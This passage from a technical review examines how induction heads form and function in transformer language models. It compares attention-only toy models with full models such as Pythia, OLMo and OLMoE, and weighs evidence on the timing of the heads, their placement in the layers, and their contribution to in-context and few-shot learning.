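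Chance also affects which layers the circuit uses. In a three-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues recorded which circuit formed as they varied two of the initial strengths: how strongly layer 2 matches on what layer 1 wrote, and how strongly layer 3 matches on what layer 2 wrote.

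A strong initial link between layers 2 and 3 often led to the circuit in those layers. But the circuit in layers 1 and 2 emerged only when both that link and the one between layers 1 and 2 started strong, although it uses only the latter. The researchers tentatively suggest that the circuit in layers 1 and 2 cooperates with the one in layers 1 and 3, since both have their previous-token head in layer 1. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs that head in layer 2. A strong start for this circuit may hinder the one in layers 1 and 3, allowing the one in layers 1 and 2 to emerge.

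A chance effect like this could also help explain why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in different layers with and without MLPs, although a single starting value should matter less in models with twelve heads per layer.

### A feed-forward layer that selects what to match

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) put a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers and analysed how the whole model trains. Their sequences are Markov chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones, called its parents. The parents need not be adjacent, and might be the tokens one and three places back. Their positions relative to the token are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next.

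In the trained model, each first-layer head copies one nearby token to the current position. The feed-forward layer selects the parents from these copied tokens, and the second attention layer attends to earlier positions with the same parents. Together, these layers form an induction head that matches on a learned feature. When there is only one parent, it reduces to an ordinary induction head.

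The feed-forward layer turns the copied tokens into a feature vector, and the second layer compares positions by the dot product of these vectors. If v(h) is what head h copied to one position and v′(h) is what it copied to another, the dot product is

sum over sets S of c_S² × (product over heads h in S of v(h)·v′(h))

Here S runs over all sets of up to D heads, and the c_S are the layer's trainable weights. When every head attends to a single token, v(h)·v′(h) is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The product over S is then 1 only if the two tokens match for every head in S. Learning which tokens are parents means making c_S large for the right set.

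Suppose three heads copy the last three tokens, but only the last two tokens are parents. The table compares three ways to score an earlier position.

| Tokens that match | Sum of all three matches | Sum of the last two | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Last and second-to-last | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Last and third-to-last | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Last only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An attention-only model can compute either sum, so it can give the third token no weight. Only the product gives a half match the same score as no match, and this advantage is small because softmax with either sum can already give a match on both parents far more attention than a half match. Edelman and colleagues found that attention-only models with three heads per layer learned chains with two parents almost perfectly, after passing through unigram and bigram stages. Models with one head per layer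 never got beyond bigrams. The feed-forward selector is therefore a good way to match several tokens, but attention-only models can also do it with enough heads.

The polynomial layer multiplies inputs together in a fixed pattern and learns only one weight for each set of heads, whereas a standard MLP learns all the weights before and after its non-linear function. With three heads, sets of up to two heads and a vocabulary of ten tokens, the feature vector has 1 + 30 + 300 = 331 entries, but the layer has only seven trainable weights. A standard MLP could compute the same products, since ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a times b when both are 0 or 1, but it would need a neuron for each pair of tokens and would have to learn what each neuron responds to.

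The more important difference for the comparison with attention-only models is that the polynomial layer cannot memorise. It compares tokens only for equality, regardless of which tokens they are, and its output is used only for matching. It cannot store that "Obama" follows "Barack", so it cannot make predictions that an induction head would otherwise learn to make.

Chen and colleagues prove that training goes through three stages. The feed-forward layer first learns to identify the parents, then each first-layer head comes to attend to one of them, and finally the second attention layer's matching sharpens. In the attention-only studies, the first layer tended to learn last. The architectures also differ in other ways, such as the first-layer heads in Chen and colleagues' model attending by position alone, so the comparison doesn't show that the feed-forward layer caused the change in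 order.

Musat and colleagues also extend their theory to ordinary feed-forward layers, but less successfully. Their argument requires the layer to give equivalent results when tokens swap roles or positions shift. Swapping tokens can work if each neuron corresponds to one token, because the swap just exchanges neurons. Shifting positions rotates the position vectors, and a function that acts on each neuron separately does not generally respect rotations, as the ReLU example above shows. The extension therefore covers, at most, feed-forward layers that ignore position. It also relies on a construction that they describe as a sketch.

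### When the answer is not in the prompt

In all these tasks, the model can copy the answer or estimate it by counting. Few-shot prompts often also require the model to infer which rule applies. Suppose one rule pairs x with p and y with q, and another pairs x with q and y with p. If the prompt is "y q x", the first rule applies and the answer is p. An induction head cannot find this answer, because x has not occurred before and p does not appear in the prompt.

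An MLP after an attention layer could solve this task with neurons that respond to a combination, such as the label q together with the question x. Two attention layers would also be enough, because a second-layer head could attend to a label when the item before it differs from the question, and its OV circuit could raise the logit of p after attending to q, and of q after attending to p. A richer set of rules would probably need many such heads, so an MLP should have a clearer advantage there. An MLP can therefore be useful for a task that copying cannot solve, but such a task does not prove that the model needs one.

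In a 2025 study of in-context meta-learning, Minegishi and colleagues trained a model on a task that requires it to infer the mapping from examples. The model formed its circuits in several phases rather than all at once, which is consistent with the gradual rise of few-shot accuracy in Pythia. For tasks like these, experiments that stop once the induction head has formed may miss much of what the model learns later.

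### When leaving out the MLP is justified

How much the missing MLP matters depends on what the task allows a model to learn.

| Study | Fixed associations to memorise | What the model must do | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | None | Copy a label | None |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads* | None | Copy a label | None |
| Edelman and colleagues | None | Estimate probabilities | None |
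| Musat and colleagues | Usual partners of common tokens | Copy or recall a token | Only in the theory |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Find the parents and estimate probabilities | Polynomial |

The defence is sound on whether the circuit can form. Attention-only models learned it in four of these studies, which used different data and training methods. Where researchers compared the models' performance with the best possible result, the models nearly matched it.

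The evidence is weaker on timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that the other 16 numbers do not help the induction head to form, but those 16 do not include an MLP, so the test cannot show whether an MLP would help or interfere. The formula from Musat and colleagues gives a reason to expect interference when the data contain something worth memorising, but four of the five tasks were designed to contain nothing of that kind. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. With a limited set of chains, a model could memorise the tables instead, as Gibson and colleagues found in a transformer with MLPs.

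Even the image task may allow some memorising. It has 78,400 possible training sequences, and a standard run draws a million samples, so each sequence appears about 13 times. The attention-only model passed the tests on held-out characters and labels, which shows that it learned a general method. A model with large MLP layers might learn some individual sequences first, which would leave less error for its induction heads to reduce.

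The image task would be convenient for testing whether and why MLPs delay induction. A standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop and used a constant learning rate, so warm-up could not hide a difference in timing. Researchers could train many copies with and without MLPs, vary the size of the MLPs, and give some characters a usual label that is right most of the time. If the MLPs delayed induction only when there was a usual label, competition from memorising those labels would be the likely cause. A delay with purely random labels would suggest that the model was memorising sequences or that the MLPs directly affected how the heads learn. Using new characters in every sequence would distinguish these two explanations.

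## How far the findings carry over to full language models

Four claims about induction heads rest mainly on small attention-only models: the heads form early and abruptly, they sit in the last layer, they appear when the in-context learning score jumps, and they produce most of that jump. Results from full language models support the first claim and contradict the second. The last two hold only partly, and how far they hold depends largely on the definition of in-context learning used.

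### The full-scale series

Besides their small models, Olsson and colleagues studied six models with MLP layers that Anthropic also used in other projects.

| Layers | Parameters, without embeddings | Width | Attention heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 512 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 768 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 1,280 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 2,048 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 3,072 | 1,152 |
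| 40 | 13 billion | 5,120 | 1,600 |

The series differs from the small models in more than size. Its deeper models are also wider, the training text is an improved version of the earlier mixture, and some heads are local, so they can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance.

All six models go through the phase change, form induction heads and end with an in-context learning score of about −0.4. The evidence is more limited than for the small models. Each model has only 14 or 15 snapshots, of which at most two or three fall near the phase change. The group also did not run a full set of ablations on these models. The computation needed for a full set grows roughly as N^1.33 for a model with N parameters, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. By that rule, the largest model would have needed about 2,000 times as much computation as the one with 42 million parameters.

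### Early formation in models of a billion parameters

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed the attention heads of three public models through training. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have one ordinary MLP in each layer. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, with 64 smaller MLPs in each layer and a router that sends each token to eight of them. It has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

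Xu tests heads on 256-token sequences in which a random pair of tokens, A B, occurs once and A appears again later. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its typical attention to other positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head if this ratio is at least 50.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest snapshot, in billions of tokens | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
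| At least three induction heads by | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Length of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |
| Share of training completed by then | 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These figures are upper limits, because the heads could have formed at any time since the previous snapshot. OLMoE already had its induction heads at the first snapshot, so its data cannot show when or how abruptly they formed. OLMo ended training with only three induction heads, and one of them passed the threshold only at the last snapshot, so its count depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

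Pythia gives the clearest picture. The head that ends up strongest had a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, the next snapshot. In a separate check at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found that the strongest head at that point had already reached 125. This agrees with the date of about step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*

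### Predicting when the heads start to form

The phase change in Olsson and colleagues' models happened after billions of tokens, but that number is not the same for all language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and context lengths in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (November 2025). Most had two layers with MLPs and 50 million parameters, and others had up to 350 million. They also used Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters.

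They took the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted a series of straight lines to its course through training, and recorded where the first bend came. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, the heads start to form after about

updates = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

tokens = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. Each Pythia update uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives 391 updates, or 0.82 billion tokens, for the start of the rise. The number of parameters had no significant effect, and the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

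Doubling the batch size lowers the number of updates needed to form induction heads by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, so a model trained with small batches can form them after far less text. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check of the formula. Its 12-layer model has 127 million parameters, and each update uses only eight passages of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives 39 million tokens for this setup. Trained from random weights, the model formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words, or 21 and 42 million tokens.

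The data also matter. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the bigram statistics of real English while controlling two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is how often the same next token then follows. The boundary between models that formed strong induction heads and models that did not was roughly

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

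For induction heads to form when 10% of tokens are repeats, the token after a repeat must also repeat about 37% of the time. When half of tokens are repeats, 20% is enough. Models trained on ordinary web text never formed induction heads if they saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time, presumably because such short passages contain too few repeated pairs.

The early, sudden formation of induction heads seen in attention-only models is also well established in models with MLPs, across a more than hundredfold range of sizes. However, the formula has no term for the presence of MLPs, because every model used to derive it had them.

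### Where the heads sit

In attention-only models, induction heads appear in the last layer. Olsson and colleagues' small models with MLPs depart from this pattern, and the full-scale series departs further, with most induction heads in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models.

The last layer has no special role in other full models either. Xu found ten induction heads at the end of training in three models with 16 layers each. Counting from the input, they are in layers 5, 8 and 8 in Pythia, layers 3, 5 and 13 in OLMo, and layers 6, 8, 10 and 13 in OLMoE. Seven of the ten are in the first half of their model's layers.

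An induction head can form in more layers of a deep model, since it needs only one earlier layer for the previous-token head. A deep model also has more later layers that could use the copied token. Both points would also apply to a deep attention-only model, but Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models have at most six layers. The heads' position in the 40-layer model could therefore be due to depth alone.

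Chance also strongly affects which heads become induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained their model three times from the same random weights in its attention and MLP layers, changing only the embeddings, tokenizer and order of the data. Induction heads appeared at 12 of the 144 head positions, and the three runs had no position in common. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, so a small shift in position, such as the one from the last layer to the second-to-last, could vary between runs.

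*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) reports that all five induction heads in a 24-layer model are in the same middle layer. The model compresses keys and values into a shared vector of 128 numbers, and the paper suggests that this compression forces the heads together. But the study had no uncompressed model for comparison, and the heads' induction scores were only 0.19 to 0.25.

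### What the first MLP does in a 12-layer model

Fittschen and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the circuit works in a model with MLPs. They studied pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on one body of text before the main training on another. Between the phases they replaced the tokenizer, embeddings and output map, so only the attention and MLP layers could retain what the model had learned. They call the model from the first phase the donor.

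In a donor trained on English, they changed the output of the first layer and measured one previous-token head and one induction head.

| Change to the first layer | Previous-token score | Prefix-matching score | Loss when copying random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| MLP output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| MLP output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
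| Attention output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

The whole circuit fails when the MLP's output is set to zero, but both heads work again when that output is replaced with its average, which is the same vector for every token. The heads therefore depend on the MLP mainly for a constant vector.

The reason lies in how this model handles position. It uses rotary position embeddings, which split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and key are otherwise the same at every position, the attention score depends only on the distance Δ between the two tokens:

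score(Δ) = sum over pairs p of A_p · cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p)

A_p is the strength of a pair, θ_p is its rotation per position, and φ_p is a fixed offset between key and query. If φ_p equals θ_p, the term is largest at a distance of one. For the fastest pair, θ is 1 radian, so the cosine is 1 at the previous token and 0.54 at both the current token and the token two positions back. Adding pairs that rotate at other speeds sharpens the peak. A head that reads a constant vector can therefore attend to the previous token regardless of what the tokens are.

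This MLP contributes to induction mostly by supplying one fixed vector. The trained model needs the MLP for this, but an attention-only model could get such a vector elsewhere, for example from a component that all its token embeddings share. The MLP therefore also shows how setting an output to zero can mislead.

Other measurements show the usual induction circuit. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads, the induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, as expected under K-composition. About 51% of that head's query arrives through the first MLP, which is direct evidence that induction heads in a model with MLPs use an extended embedding. But the head still matches random tokens when the MLP's output is replaced with its average, so it can do this without the token-specific part of that output. Zeroing the attention output damages the matching much more. Three first-layer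 heads copy the current token into the residual stream, much like the first-layer heads that feed the queries in two-layer attention-only models.

### Individual heads change while the circuit keeps working

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reported averaged scores, which could not show whether individual induction heads last. Xu tested every head separately and found that many do not last. Xu divided the number of heads in both the early and final circuits by the number in either, which gave 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Pythia had five early heads and three final ones, with two in common. In OLMo, the overlap is low because heads joined late.

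Two of OLMoE's early heads had selectivities above 150 but fell to 3 or less by the end of training. By contrast, early induction heads persisted in the model studied in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, though that model's training involved copying whole layers.

Xu then removed heads to see whether those that had lost the induction pattern still mattered. Removing three such heads from Pythia lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points early in training but had no harmful effect at the end, when all three attended mainly to the start token. In OLMoE, two of the heads had instead begun to attend from each token to its earlier copy, and removing one of these still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. So did removing another head that had always attended this way and was never an induction head. Removing random heads from the same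 layer changed accuracy by only about 0.5 points. At the end of training, the models get only about 4% to 5% of the test's random tokens right, so a 3-point drop is relatively large but sensitive to noise.

Xu interprets the copy-finding heads as one step of the induction circuit. The basic K-composition circuit has no such step, because the induction head finds the match itself. The result fits the more detailed account from two-layer attention-only models, in which heads that attend to copies of the current token contribute to the induction head's query. The result could also reflect a circuit based on positions, like the one Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, but OLMoE uses rotary embeddings, which add no position vectors to the residual stream.

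### Whether the in-context learning jump depends on the heads

In the full-scale series, the in-context learning score appears to improve at the same time as induction heads form, though there are only 15 snapshots to judge the timing by. The score is a poor guide to how large models use context. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain nearly all their advantage over small ones very early in a text, more than half of it within the first ten tokens. After the 50th token, large models gain no more than small models do. But their loss is already lower by then, so the same gain may be harder to achieve and may need additional mechanisms.

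Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, went beyond timing by changing what the models read. They used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and estimated how much each training passage influences an induction head:

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ s

The vectors g and s are the slopes of the loss on the passage and of the head's induction score with respect to the head's weights, and H is a matrix that describes the loss's curvature. The product −H⁻¹g is roughly how the weights would move if the passage counted slightly more in training, and multiplying it by s estimates the resulting change in the score.

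They then repeated a stretch of training around the time when the heads form, removing or duplicating the most influential passages, which made up at most 10% of the total. Removing them delayed the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen passages had almost no effect. The in-context learning score moved with the heads in both directions. (Their version subtracts the average loss over the first 50 tokens instead of the loss at the 50th.)

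Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than the two appearing at the same point in training, but the experiment changed the data, not the heads. Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. Such text could strengthen any mechanism that benefits from repetition, and any of these mechanisms could raise the in-context learning score. Chen and colleagues accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

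The delays were also temporary, since the heads eventually reached similar scores under every treatment. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the passages in the critical period, the induction score still rose. Repetitive documents speed up the process, but ordinary text is enough for it to happen. Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition makes the induction score rise more steeply but does not change when the rise starts. This may be compatible with the speed-up, because a steeper rise reaches any given level sooner.

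A more decisive test would be to prevent induction heads from forming without changing the training text, then measure how much of the score remained. Delaying the heads for part of training does not show what a model would learn without them.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

The strongest challenge to the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning comes from few-shot tasks. Todd and colleagues (2024) and Hendel and colleagues (2023) found that when a prompt gives examples of a task, the model's activations contain a compact representation of that task, which Todd and colleagues called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without useful examples.

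In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head on a task such as giving antonyms, they first averaged its output over prompts that demonstrate the task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the right relation, and replaced the head's output with the average. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. If that probability rises from 5% to 25%, the head scores 0.20.

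Induction heads and function-vector heads were defined as the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, because in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) and Bansal and colleagues (2023), the latter studying a model with 66 billion parameters, concluded that removing induction heads harms few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same when they removed the heads with the highest induction scores. But some of those heads also had high function-vector scores, so they repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about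 as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still sharply reduced few-shot accuracy, and the difference between the two tests grew with model size.

The order reversed when in-context learning was measured by loss. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads therefore matter more for in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues defined it than for few-shot learning.

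In Yin and Steinhardt's models below 160 million parameters, removing either group of heads changed the loss-based measure no more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues had found clear effects in small models with MLPs, but the two studies used different models and ablations. Yin and Steinhardt removed many heads at once and replaced their outputs with averages, while Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero at a time. The results therefore can't be combined into one estimate of how much induction heads contribute.

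Literal induction usually cannot supply the answer in few-shot tasks such as antonyms, because the answer does not appear among the examples. The ablations show that induction heads contribute little to such tasks in a fully trained large model. They are weaker evidence about prompts whose answers are in the text, or about how the model first learned to do few-shot tasks.

The course of training suggests that induction heads have a role in how models acquire few-shot learning. In Pythia, few-shot accuracy starts to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000, when induction heads appear. Function-vector heads emerge at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, so they cannot explain the early improvement. Many of them begin as induction heads, with induction scores that rise early in training and decline as their function-vector scores grow. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector head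 become an induction head.

One proposed explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Another possibility is that function-vector heads come to do both jobs, in which case a lower induction score would mean only that they divide their attention among more uses. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms accuracy, which is hard to explain if the function depends on combining the two mechanisms. Some function-vector heads never have high induction scores, so not every function-vector head has to pass through an induction stage. Testing whether the model as a whole needs that stage would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

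### The case for continuity and its main rival

Olsson and colleagues argued that the simplest explanation for large models is that they work like small ones. Every measurement they could make looked similar from small attention-only models to models with 13 billion parameters. If the mechanism changed at some size, they would have expected at least one of these measurements to show it.

Later work supports part of this argument. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues works for both small and large models, which would be surprising if their induction heads were different phenomena. The circuit in Fittschen and colleagues' model has the same main parts as the circuit in two-layer attention-only models. Both results concern how induction heads form and work, not how much they contribute.

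Yin and Steinhardt offer an answer to Olsson and colleagues' question about how much induction heads contribute. In the smallest Pythia model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but in the larger models function-vector heads mattered much more. The balance between the two mechanisms can therefore change a great deal with model size while the in-context learning score stays at about −0.4, because the score measures something other than few-shot accuracy.

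The main alternative explanation for the improvement is that other kinds of head composition also form during the phase change. Olsson and colleagues thought that, in models above some size, these could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

Function-vector heads emerge about 16 times later in training than induction heads, so they are not a good example of this. They show that an important mechanism can develop after the phase change, which is a different problem for the continuity argument. Xu's data are ambiguous. In Pythia, large numbers of previous-token heads and heads that attend to their own position appear by the same snapshot as induction heads, as expected under the alternative. In OLMo, they reach similar numbers only at 117 and 52 billion tokens, long after the first induction heads. But Xu's milestone for these types is 30 heads, compared with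 three for induction heads, so the dates are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues' tests on individual heads do not settle the matter either, because they measured induction and would not reveal a head that was learning another way to use context.

Fittschen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for induction, though in a small model. After 30 million words of the main training, their English donor had a perplexity of 70.9, against 88.4 for a model trained from random weights. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the difference is 0.22 nats per token. They then copied parts of the donor into a randomly initialized model before the main training, or replaced the same parts of the donor with random weights.

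| Parts | Share of the gain when copied into a random model | Share left when made random in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |

They also built the circuit by hand in a random model, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights. They wrote in the constant from the first MLP, the previous-token heads, the induction heads and the heads that copy the current token. This model reached a perplexity of 70.5, slightly better than the donor's. An induction circuit alone is therefore enough to produce the whole early advantage.

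The test is limited evidence about the phase change. The model trained for another 30 million words after receiving the circuit, so other mechanisms could have formed sooner by using its previous-token heads. Fittschen and colleagues also measured perplexity, not in-context learning. The advantage fell from up to 45% after 10 million words to about 1% after 300 million, because the model that started from random weights had formed its own induction heads by then.

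### Why a difference cannot be credited to the MLPs

Full language models differ from attention-only ones in depth, width, training text, tokenizer, learning rate and position encoding, as well as in having MLPs. Comparing two models that differ in all these ways can be misleading even when the measurements are precise.

Applying the formula from Aoyama and colleagues to models from other studies gives an example. All token counts are in billions.

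| Models | MLPs | Passages × tokens per update | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fittschen and colleagues, 12 layers | Yes | 8 × 2,048 | 0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two layers | No | 100 × 1,024 | 0.15 | 0.87–1.74 |
| Olsson and colleagues, two to six layers | With and without | About 125 × 8,192 | 0.37 | 1–3 |

In the bottom row, models with and without MLPs formed induction heads at about the same time, several times later than the formula predicts. This is evidence against concluding from the top two rows that induction heads form at least six times sooner in models with MLPs. Something other than MLPs must explain most of the delay in the bottom row, such as the long learning-rate warm-up or a context length beyond the range that Aoyama and colleagues fitted. The model from Hoogland and colleagues had no warm-up, but its vocabulary of 5,000 tokens was a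 tenth the size of GPT-2's, and the formula does not account for vocabulary or learning rate.

OLMo and OLMoE are more closely matched but use different kinds of MLP. Xu found that the share of OLMo's heads that attend mainly to the start token jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, while in OLMoE it rose gradually. Xu attributes the smoother rise to the expert MLPs. But there is only one run of each model. Xu lists the same collection of web text for both, but OLMoE trained on 5.1 trillion tokens and OLMo on 3.0 trillion, and OLMoE processed twice as many tokens per update. Even a perfectly matched pair would show the effect of replacing one MLP with many, not the effect of having no MLPs.
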